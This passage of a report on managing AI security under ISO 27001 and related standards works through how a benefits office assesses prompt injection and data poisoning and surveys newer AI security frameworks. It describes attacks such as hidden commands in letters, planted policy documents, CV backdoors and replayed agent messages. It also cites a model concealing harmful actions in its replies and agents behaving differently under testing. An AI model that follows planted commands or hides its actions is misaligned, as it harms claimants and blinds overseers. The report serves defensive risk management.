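| Severe | The harm affects more than ten households, or nobody can undo it | 1% |

Many organisations use a coloured grid of "low", "medium" and "high" instead. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) cites research that found such grids arbitrary and inconsistent, and recommends estimating frequencies and losses. These estimates are still guesses, but a colleague can see which one affects the result most and challenge it. Using numbers also helps meet the requirement that repeated assessments give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

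### How likely a planted command is to succeed

The first risk is that the assistant follows a command hidden in a letter. The office guesses that 200 hostile letters will arrive in a year and that each has a 1% chance of success. If p is the chance that one letter succeeds and n is the number of letters, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Each letter fails with probability 0.99, so all 200 fail with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%. If a more resistant model lowers p to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 18%. With 2,000 hostile letters at that lower rate, it rises to about 86%.

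The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of real letters. Suppose all 200 are copies of one template, which either works every time or never works. If the template has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1% instead of 87%, but if it does work, all 200 attempts will succeed.

Published tests show some of this clustering. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a screen-based test without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 tries would have been practically certain, but the actual rate was 78.6%.

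An adaptive attacker violates the assumption in the other direction, because each failure helps the attacker write a better letter. The attacker can also practise on the same commercial model elsewhere and send the office only a letter that worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition and found that those against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. If a letter has a 50% chance of working, sending two copies gives a 75% chance of at least one success, even if the average letter has only a 1% chance.

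The office therefore uses the formula only for people who copy a trick from the internet or make a casual attempt. For a skilled attacker, it assumes the command will succeed and assesses how much harm would follow.

### Where the success rate comes from

The 1% figure needs a source, because clause 6.1.2 requires a realistic likelihood. Published rates are a starting point, but they vary widely. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted success rates of 0.2% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for one against GPT-5.6 Sol. If 200 letters were each an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 33% for Claude Opus 5 and more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

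An attack's chance of success depends as much on the type of task as on the model. On the benchmark of known attacks, Anthropic reports that attackers with 15 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, and 0.0% when it used ordinary software tools. The office's assistant is closer to the tool-using case, and the office's estimate could be far too high or too low if it used a rate from the wrong kind of test.

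A headline rate may also leave out some of the harm. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% generally counts only attacks that its reply concealed. Its replies concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A false edit to a case record does damage even if the draft reply mentions it.

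Some suppliers publish little about how well their models resist prompt injection. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had published results for Claude Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.x. The companies have since replaced all three models, but an office with no published figure still has to run its own tests or use a cautious guess.

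### What removing the edit right changes

The assistant's account can edit any record, so one successful letter could change the bank details of many claimants. The impact would be severe, and its estimated likelihood is 87%, against a limit of 1%. No plausible improvement in the model would bring the risk within the limit.

The office removes the assistant's right to edit, so a caseworker has to enter any change the assistant suggests. The office also lets the assistant read only the case it is working on, so that a planted command cannot fill a draft with other people's data.

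The chance that the assistant follows a planted command is still 87%, because the letters and the model are the same. The impact is lower, because a successful command can now distort a draft, which a caseworker will usually correct, but can't change a payment. Huwyler's method makes the same distinction by treating each control as reducing either the frequency or the size of losses.

Suppose a false edit costs the office €8,000 on average. A distorted draft costs €100 in staff time if the caseworker catches it and €2,000 if it reaches the claimant, which happens one time in ten. The average cost of a distorted draft is then €290.

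| Arrangement | Expected successes a year | Average cost of each | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as bought | 2 | €8,000 | €16,000 |
| Model ten times as resistant, edit right kept | 0.2 | €8,000 | €1,600 |
| Same model, edit right removed | 2 | €290 | €580 |
| Both changes | 0.2 | €290 | €58 |

The costs are invented, and an average doesn't show the rare case in which one letter alters hundreds of records, so removing the edit right looks less valuable than it is. Removing it would also add about 167 hours of work a year, assuming 10,000 manual edits at one minute each.

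The result depends on how the office describes the event. The office records it as "the assistant follows a planted command" and lists the possible consequences under it. If the register had defined the risk as "a planted command changes a case record", removing the edit right would have reduced the likelihood almost to zero. The office uses the broader description because the narrower one, though also legitimate, could lead it to close the entry while the assistant still follows planted commands.

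### A false document in the policy store

The second risk is that someone adds a false policy document, and the assistant then tells claimants they have 40 days to appeal when they have 30. This risk doesn't depend on the number of hostile letters, because one document can affect every later answer on the subject. The office needs to estimate how likely anyone is to plant one at all.

Sixty staff can edit the shared drive that the assistant searches. The office guesses that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being used to plant a document, either by its owner or by someone who has stolen the password. The chance that at least one account is used this way in a year is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 5.8%. To be cautious, the office assumes that the assistant will find the document and repeat its contents.

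About 30 replies a week mention the appeal deadline. If nobody notices the error for 12 weeks, about 360 claimants receive the wrong date, so the impact is severe and 5.8% is well over the 1% limit.

Allowing only five trained editors to change the collection lowers the chance of this risk to about 0.5%, while removing the assistant's edit right has no effect on it. Asking the assistant a fixed set of policy questions every Monday would reduce the number of replies affected by a false deadline from 360 to about 30. That impact is still severe under the office's criteria, so the weekly check would not have been enough by itself.

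The guess of 0.1% has less evidence behind it than the success rate for letters, since nobody publishes tests of how often staff accounts plant false documents. It also leaves out cases where an honest editor adds a forged circular. Huwyler describes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk, which fits the office's estimate. But at most nine of the 133 public incidents from 2025 that he classified could have been poisoning, and poisoning is hard to notice, so the data are poor evidence of its true frequency.

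A poisoned base model needs its own entry in the risk register. The office cannot calculate how likely poisoning is, so it records the uncertainty, relies on the supplier controls, and checks that the limits on the assistant's permissions would also contain the damage from a backdoor.

### Choosing controls and comparing them with Annex A

Under clause 6.1.3, the office chooses its controls before it turns to Annex A. An office that starts by ticking off the titles in Annex A may overlook the edit right, because no title mentions an AI assistant.

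The 2013 edition described Annex A as a "comprehensive list". The current edition describes it as a list of "possible" controls, as shown in the marked-up comparison of the two editions in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022).

The control titles in the next table match the contents list of ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on ISO 27001's controls, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The other two columns contain an interpretation of each control for an AI system, because Annex A does not provide one.

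| Annex A control | Against prompt injection | Against data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 Threat intelligence | Follow new injection techniques and ways of hiding text | Follow reports of poisoned models and datasets |
| 5.9 Inventory of information and other associated assets | List prompts, tools and the assistant's accounts | List models, training data, document stores and saved notes |
| 5.15 Access control | Set rules for what the assistant may do after it reads outside text | Set rules for who may add documents or training records |
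| 5.19 Information security in supplier relationships | Assess the model's supplier before giving the assistant access to cases | Find out what the supplier knows about its training data |
| 5.20 Addressing information security within supplier agreements | Require attack test results for the whole service | Require evidence of how the supplier screens data |
| 5.21 Managing information security in the ICT supply chain | Identify every plug-in that puts text into the prompt | Identify the base model inside a resold product |
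| 5.22 Monitoring, review and change management of supplier services | Repeat attack tests when the supplier changes the model or its filters | Repeat the fixed policy questions after the same changes |
| 5.23 Information security for use of cloud services | Find out which protective settings the office must switch on | Make sure the office can export a clean copy of its documents |
| 5.24 Information security incident management planning and preparation | Decide who can disconnect the assistant's tools | Decide who can withdraw a document or roll back a model |
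| 5.25 Assessment and decision on information security events | Consider an attack when a draft is strange, as well as a model error | Consider poisoning when wrong answers cluster on one subject |
| 5.26 Response to information security incidents | Cut off tools and delete any saved notes from the letter | Remove the source and correct the affected cases |
| 5.27 Learning from information security incidents | Add the letter to the office's attack tests | Add the subject to the fixed questions |
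| 5.28 Collection of evidence | Keep the original letter, the full prompt and the tool calls | Keep the false record, its history and the model version |
| 6.3 Information security awareness, education and training | Teach caseworkers that text they paste in can carry commands | Teach editors to check where a document came from |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Remove the right to edit case records | Limit who can change the search index or retrain a model |
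| 8.3 Information access restriction | Let the assistant read only the case it is working on | Keep unreviewed files out of policy searches |
| 8.8 Management of technical vulnerabilities | Fix known product flaws and record injection as a lasting weakness | Check for reported backdoors in the model the office uses |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Block outside images, links and recipients | Helps only if a backdoor tries to send data out |
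| 8.15 Logging | Record each tool call and the text that came before it | Record which documents the assistant used for each answer |
| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Look for tool calls that do not fit the caseworker's request | Look for unexplained changes in answers or scores |
| 8.25 Secure development life cycle | Reassess the assistant whenever it gains a tool | Include data collection and retraining in the life cycle |
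| 8.26 Application security requirements | State which actions outside text must never cause | State which sources the assistant may use for rules and deadlines |
| 8.27 Secure system architecture and engineering principles | Separate the part that reads letters from any part that acts | Separate reviewed documents from incoming files |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Enforce limits in software, outside the system prompt | Check hashes and signatures before loading data or models |
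| 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance | Attack the assistant many times and report the success rate | Compare answers before and after documents change |
| 8.32 Change management | Treat a new prompt, tool or model version as a change | Treat a new batch of documents or training data as a change |

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a shorter mapping to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It lists input validation, least privilege and access enforcement as example controls for prompt injection. For poisoning, it lists integrity checks and two controls on suppliers. It says an organisation should choose among them based on a risk assessment. Annex A has no control named after input validation, so an office that relied on control titles alone could easily overlook it.

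### The statement of applicability

Besides giving reasons, the statement of applicability has to show whether the office has implemented each control. These are four of its entries:

| Control | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | A planted command could change any case record | In place, edit right removed |
| 8.16 Monitoring activities | A caseworker who sees only the draft would miss a hidden tool call | Due in June |
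| Weekly policy questions (the office's own control) | One false document could affect hundreds of replies | In place |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | Left out, because the office buys finished products and commissions no software | Not applicable |

The Statement of Applicability covers the whole ISMS, so a single line per control can mislead. It may list access control as implemented because staff accounts have it, even though the assistant does not. The office therefore adds a note wherever a control works differently for the assistant.

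### Accepting what remains

After treatment, the main remaining risk from letters is that a planted command distorts a reply and the caseworker sends it. With a 1% chance that the command works and one distorted draft in ten getting past the caseworker, each hostile letter has a 0.1% chance of causing this. Over 200 hostile letters, the chance of it happening at least once is 18%, above the 10% limit for a serious impact.

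The office adds marking and filtering, which halve the success rate in its own tests. This lowers the chance to 9.5%, just within the limit, but the margin means little because the number of hostile letters is a guess. The chance would be 1% with 20 hostile letters and 63% with 2,000.

Under clause 6.1.3, the head of operations has to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The record should give the range, the guesses behind it and the possibility that a skilled attacker will succeed at the first attempt, because "9.5%, acceptable" alone would hide all three. The head of operations accepts the risk for six months, on condition that staff count hostile letters and report every distorted reply that reaches a claimant.

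Claimants would bear the harm but have no say in the decision, which is a reason to treat irreversible harm separately. Willison (2026) advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. If the law did not allow the office to reopen a late appeal, a wrong deadline would count as severe even if it affected only one household. The office would then need ordinary software to insert deadlines from a checked table instead of leaving them to the model.

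### Keeping the assessment up to date

Clause 8 requires the office to control the outside services it relies on. It also requires the office to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs. For the assistant, significant changes include a new model version, a new tool, a new source of documents and a published attack on the product.

Clause 9.1 requires the office to decide what to measure, how, when and by whom. Suppose staff find 140 hostile letters in the first six months, when the estimate implied 100. At 280 a year, the chance that a distorted reply reaches a claimant rises from 9.5% to about 13%, which is over the limit. The true number of hostile letters is probably higher, because staff count only those they detect. The head of operations then has to add a control or stop using the assistant on some kinds of letter.

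Internal auditors check whether the controls exist in practice, and clause 9.2 requires them to be impartial. They might use the assistant's account to try to edit a test record. If the edit goes through because a software update restored the old permissions, the office has a nonconformity under clause 10.2. The office then removes the edit permission again, checks the edits made since the update and finds out why nobody noticed. It also looks for other accounts with the same problem and later confirms that the fix has lasted. Top management considers the results in its regular review.

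Finding and correcting excess permissions fits ISO 27001 well. *AI penetration tests, user education, and more*, advice from the consultancy GRC Solutions, treats such a finding the same way as an audit nonconformity, and AI testing as part of checking whether the standard's controls are adequate.

### Where the standard fits poorly

Control 8.8 requires an organisation to learn about technical vulnerabilities, assess its exposure and take appropriate measures. Security teams usually do this by installing a patch and marking the vulnerability as closed. That works for a product flaw such as EchoLeak, but no supplier offers a patch for prompt injection itself. If the office tracks prompt injection as an ordinary vulnerability, it will stay overdue indefinitely or someone will mark it as closed while the risk remains. It belongs in the risk register as a lasting condition, with an owner and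 a review date.

Testing under control 8.29 is also difficult because an attack test produces a success rate rather than a pass or fail result. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. In June, Willison said that although an assistant had withstood 6,000 attempts, this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

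Attack success rates also depend on the test. The chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the figures Schneier quoted in July, but 4.8% in Anthropic's September results. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark figures it reports. Clause 9.1 states that methods should produce comparable and reproducible results, which favours a fixed test. But realistic security testing needs new attacks. The office can use a fixed set of attacks to follow trends and a new set to look for new weaknesses, and report the two rates separately.

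The third difficulty is that the model can change without anyone at the office doing anything. Control 8.32 puts changes through a formal procedure, which normally begins when a member of staff requests a change, but a supplier can update a model overnight or use different models for different requests. In the benchmark of known attacks, Anthropic's classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model.

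Other parts of the standard cover such changes. Clause 8.1 requires the office to review the consequences of unintended changes, and control 5.22 requires it to monitor changes in supplier services. These requirements only help if the office finds out about a change, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice, a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and regular tests that might reveal unannounced changes.

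Amendment 1 to the standard added wording on climate action, as the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27001:2022* (2026) notes, but did not fill these gaps. The existing clauses are general enough to cover AI, but the office has to interpret how they apply.

### Whether a certified office can have an insecure assistant

An office could do all this work and earn a certificate while its assistant remained easy to attack. One reason is that the office sets its own boundary and limits. Another is that an office can have all the required documentation and still have guessed the attacks' success rate badly, even with all 14 items that ISO27001security, a website about the standard, lists as required for certification.

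The objection shows that a certificate doesn't prove an assistant is secure. The process is still useful, because it led this office to find and remove the forgotten edit permission and to restrict who can add policy documents. An office could take these steps without being certified, and certification doesn't guarantee that it will.

A stronger version of the objection is that paperwork takes time away from engineering and makes a bad decision look respectable. An office could write "0.01%" in the register, calculate a 2% annual chance and accept the risk without testing anything. An auditor could challenge this because the standard requires realistic likelihoods and valid results, but the auditor has to know enough about prompt injection to ask where the figure came from.

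Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore also ask the office for the scope document, which shows whether the ISMS includes the assistant, and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the office claims to have. The most informative evidence to ask for is the risk entry for the assistant, with its test results and list of permissions, although the office may have good reason to show it only in confidence.

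## AI security standards and government control catalogues

Agencies using ISO/IEC 27001 have to work out for themselves how its controls apply to an AI system, as the benefits office did with Annex A. Several newer documents cover part of this, but only one of those below is binding law, and some are unfinished.

| Document | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on attacks against AI systems | Voluntary, no certification | Published October 2026 |
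| ISO/IEC 42001, requirements for an AI management system | Voluntary, optional certification | Published 2023 |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Voluntary additions to a catalogue that US federal agencies must use | Outline of the first overlay |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Voluntary | Published 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European security baseline for AI | Voluntary | Published January 2026 |
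| Ireland's guidelines for public bodies | Advisory | Published |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Six agencies' guidance on AI agents | Advisory | Published May 2026 |

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026), published on 14 October, covers security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences throughout a system's life, and ways to detect and mitigate them. Its scope includes government entities that develop or use AI. The standard contains guidance, not requirements, so an auditor can't certify an agency against it.

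According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard has three main clauses:

- **Clause 5** deals with applying information security to AI systems.
- **Clause 6** describes the ways an attacker can compromise an AI system.
- **Clause 7** covers mitigations, including how they interact with threats and with each other.

An agency with an ISMS could use clause 6 as a list of threats for its risk assessment and clause 7 as a source of controls. However, one safeguard can weaken another. For example, an agency that deletes prompts after a day to protect claimants' privacy loses the evidence it would need to trace a prompt injection.

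Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps attacks to assets and life cycle stages, which could help an agency check its asset list. Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this to protect patient records, but any participating hospital could then send poisoned updates to the shared model.

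ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection. It gives each about a page, describing the threat, what an attack could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough to start an entry in a risk register, but an agency will need more detail to design a control. OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a free, 383-page guide from a non-profit community of security specialists, and it says it shaped the standard.

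ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and giving little coverage to accidents or insiders. This gap matters less to an agency that already has an ISMS, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers staff access and human error. A more serious criticism is that the standard deals with threats to the system's owner, not to its users or third parties. An agency that rated its risks only by the damage to itself would underrate the risk of a false appeal deadline.

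The standard also took a long time to produce. Work began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* says ISO standards usually take three years or more, while AI risks and controls change daily.

Agents may be the largest gap. In *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090*, Cowper (2026) argues that the standard's final draft treated prompt injection as a threat to a single request and overlooked attacks on a sequence of actions. For example, an intruder could resend a valid message from an earlier step, such as a refund approval, to make the agent act on it again. Cowper's company sells a product that addresses all four gaps the paper lists, and the paper criticises the draft, not the published text. But attacks on agents' memory do take place over many sessions, so an agency that uses agents should add these threats to its register itself.

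### ISO/IEC 42001 and a shared risk process

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the equivalent of an ISMS for how an organisation develops and uses AI. It covers harms that can occur without an attacker, such as an assistant inventing a deadline or a model treating one group of claimants unfairly.

ISO/IEC 42001 has its own Annex A, with 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and provenance, the AI system life cycle and supplier relations. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard contains no technical security controls and leaves those to ISO/IEC 27001. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that its product resists prompt injection. Certificates should become more consistent, because a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets rules for auditors' competence and the length of audits.

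The two standards use the same clause structure, from context in clause 4 to improvement in clause 10, so an agency can run both systems through one risk process. The benefits office could do it like this:

| Step | For ISO/IEC 27001 | Added for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | List the assistant, its documents and its accounts | State whether the office develops AI, uses it or both |
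| Assess risks | Look for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Assess the effects on individuals and society, whether or not anyone attacks |
| Choose controls | Compare them with the 93 in Annex A | Compare them with the 38 in the other Annex A |
| Record the choice | Write a statement of applicability | Write a second statement from the same register |
| Accept the residual risk | The head of operations decides | The head of operations also sees the expected harm to claimants |
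| Review | Carry out audits and a management review | Use the same audits and meetings, with more on the agenda |

The planted policy document from the earlier example would then need only one entry in the risk register. That entry would describe the loss of integrity for ISO/IEC 27001 and people losing their right to appeal for ISO/IEC 42001. One owner would review both and approve a single treatment plan.

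A shared process can also show when a security control harms the public. Suppose the office filters commands out of letters, but the filter also deletes a genuine request from 1 in 200 letters in the national language and 1 in 40 letters in other languages. If the office receives 9,000 letters in the national language and 1,000 in other languages, 45 people in the first group and 25 in the second lose a request. A security team that looked only at blocked attacks might call the filter a success, and a separate AI team might not discover the unequal error rate until months later.

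Running management systems for both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 takes more work than running one, and certification costs more. An agency mainly concerned with poisoning and prompt injection should put ISO/IEC 27001 first, because it covers access control, logging and incident response. The agency can also use the impact assessment from ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking a second certificate.

### NIST's control overlays

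US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which is much longer and more detailed than Annex A. A control overlay is a selection of controls from such a catalogue, tailored to one type of system. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI and says organisations can use them in full, in part or not at all.

NIST builds each overlay in three steps:

1. **Map attacks to controls.** NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks and finds the SP 800-53 controls that address each one.
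2. **Identify the controls already in place.** NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.
3. **Tailor the controls.** NIST adds advice on how each control applies to the chosen use of AI.

For example, control SA-11(02), which is not in the moderate baseline, covers threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by developers. The outline applies it during training and deployment, and advises developers to track weaknesses in the model, the datasets and the tools. The entry ends with the codes of the relevant attacks, including NISTAML.013 for data poisoning. An agency that already uses these codes in its risk register could look up the matching controls directly.

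The January 2026 outline covers 11 controls in this way, five of which are in the moderate baseline. It lists another 48 as candidates, including input validation, provenance and automatic voltage control.

The assumed baseline can leave gaps for agencies that use ISO/IEC 27001 and borrow from the overlays, because an overlay may include an enhancement to a control without the control itself. For example, the outline includes SC-07(10), which is about preventing data from leaving the system, but not the basic boundary protection that it extends. An agency that copied only the overlay could test for leaks across a boundary it had never secured. The moderate level may also be too low for some public systems, such as one that holds the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. NIST intends to revisit the assumption after hearing from reviewers.

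#### The CV-screening use case

The outline applies the method to two uses of predictive AI. In one, a model uses an organisation's own sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and carries out the first round of screening. The organisation then updates the model with the results of interviews and hiring.

That last step lets outsiders plant a backdoor like the one in the fraud example. A recruitment firm could put an unusual phrase in the CVs of its strongest candidates, many of whom get jobs, and later add it to the CVs of weaker ones. Input validation might not catch an innocent-looking phrase, but provenance records would show that the CVs came from one firm.

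This overlay does not cover commands hidden in CVs, which work only on language models. An agency that screens CVs with a language model needs the planned overlay for generative AI. Which overlay applies depends on the technology, even when the task is the same.

The outline suggests that software should check incoming data for system-level commands, much as it identifies SQL injection. That may work for a predictive model's supporting software, but applying the advice to language models would be risky because it would encourage the comparison that David C calls dangerous.

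#### Planned volumes and the change of name

NIST plans five volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents |

Agencies most need guidance on prompt injection, but the volumes that should mainly cover it, on generative AI and agents, come later in the series. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. It expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

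NIST had apparently not released a public draft of its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) by 20 October 2026, when it last updated the project's page. The page offers only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline.

The update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier publications keep their old wording, so it helps to search for guidance under both names. The new abbreviation is also awkward in this catalogue, where "SI" already labels the system and information integrity controls, such as SI-10 (input validation).

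### Other frameworks an agency can use

NIST's Cyber AI Profile works at a higher level than the overlays. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes, to AI. National Law Review reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with a fuller public draft to follow. NIST's project page, which now uses the name *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI, but only the first subject deals directly with poisoning and prompt injection. The profile could help senior managers set priorities, but the overlays will be more useful to staff who configure systems.

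MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, published SAFE-AI in 2025. Like NIST's overlays, SAFE-AI links attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls, but it starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. It can serve as a partial substitute until NIST's overlays for generative AI and agents are ready.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) first issued its baseline in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards organisations had to approve by vote. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that ETSI published the standard on 15 January 2026. The standard sets out 13 principles across five phases, starting with secure design, and covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It is closer to a list of actions than ISO/IEC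 27090 is, so an agency could more easily check a system against it.

NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* adapts this baseline for Ireland's public sector, reducing it to seven principles that cover design, assets, controls and suppliers, testing, oversight, operation and retirement. Each principle comes with questions that a small organisation can answer without AI security specialists. The questions include whether checks protect the training data pipeline against injection or poisoning, and whether the organisation's asset record includes prompts and connectors as well as models and datasets.

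The guidelines also include two worked examples, a browser-based office assistant and a public chatbot. They are advisory and state that following them does not prove legal compliance or replace accepting risk. NCSC-IE recommends applying them within a wider security framework called CyFun rather than as a separate exercise. An agency with an ISO/IEC 27001 system could likewise use the questions as prompts for its risk assessment.

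### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This category includes systems for recruitment, for law enforcement and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A tool that only summarises policy documents usually falls outside it.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it also requires a system to be resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A hidden command that raises a candidate's score is such an attempt.

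The duty falls mainly on the provider, which is usually the supplier. But an agency becomes a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A benefits office that commissions a model to assess eligibility could therefore have to meet Article 15 itself.

#### When it applies

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also gives the 2027 date.

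Cooley, a law firm, also lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. This could mislead an agency into thinking that all its systems have until then. The date comes from Article 111(2), which covers the transition for existing systems and which Eduverse places under the heading *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* also describes it as a deadline for older systems.

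A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in 2028 must comply from the start, even if its only customers are public bodies. One already on the market before December 2027 has until August 2030, unless a significant change to its design means it must comply sooner. AI suppliers change their models often, so an agency shouldn't count on the later date.

#### The draft standard behind it

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of security or set a maximum attack success rate. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in its provisions and try to connect its legal terms with machine learning research.

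European standards are supposed to supply the detail. If the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, regulators will presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May, is a draft of the standard for Article 15(5). It is not yet a European Standard and gives no such presumption.

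The draft defines data poisoning broadly enough to include data that a system retrieves while running, so a planted policy document would count as poisoning. It has separate subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but covers threats to generative AI in a single subsection of about a page. This imbalance follows the wording of Article 15, and it gives suppliers of assistants less guidance than suppliers of predictive models.

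Its testing clause is more promising because it covers tests of resistance to poisoning, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and criteria for accepting the results. A supplier that must state what its test attackers knew will find it harder to present uninformed attackers' low success rate as proof of safety. Providers may use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, but they must justify this in their technical documentation.

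### Whether AI security needs its own management

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations to handle AI security within their established security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other systems. Existing frameworks also offer proven principles, such as identity management and layered defence.

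In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Regular access reviews and narrower permissions, both standard parts of an ISMS, would have prevented much of the harm.

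The case for AI-specific management rests on gaps in established frameworks. As the benefits office found, routines built around patches and pass-or-fail tests are poorly suited to prompt injection. Staff skilled in server security may not know that a policy document can contain instructions an AI system might follow. A separate AI team can build that expertise and look for harms to the public that a security team might overlook.

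The six agencies concede part of this case, writing that standards for agents are immature and that governance designed for people does not always suit autonomous systems. Agents may also behave differently during testing. Much of the advice is specific to agents, such as giving each one its own cryptographic identity and rechecking its permissions at each action.

The two positions therefore differ more over who makes the decisions than over safeguards. If an AI board approves a new assistant and a security board approves its access to case records, each may assume that the other has considered prompt injection. A single register with one owner for each risk avoids this problem. The draft European standard takes the same approach. It sets AI-specific measures but no separate risk management system, and an annex recommends including AI in the ISMS.

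Integration is the better choice for an agency with a working ISMS, provided specialists write the AI tests and have the authority to object. Adding AI to a neglected ISMS would achieve little. An agency without a working risk process could start with the Irish questions and build the process around its first AI system.

Managing AI separately could also leave staff spending their time comparing overlapping documents. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that it, NIST, OWASP and other bodies have agreed to coordinate through a forum called MOSAIC. One participant, Rob van der Veer, founded OWASP's AI Exchange and co-edits the security standard for the EU AI Act. These connections should make the documents more consistent, but they also make agreement among them weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

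### The advice on agents and how governments use them

The same six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as eliminating a repetitive, low-value task instead of automating it.

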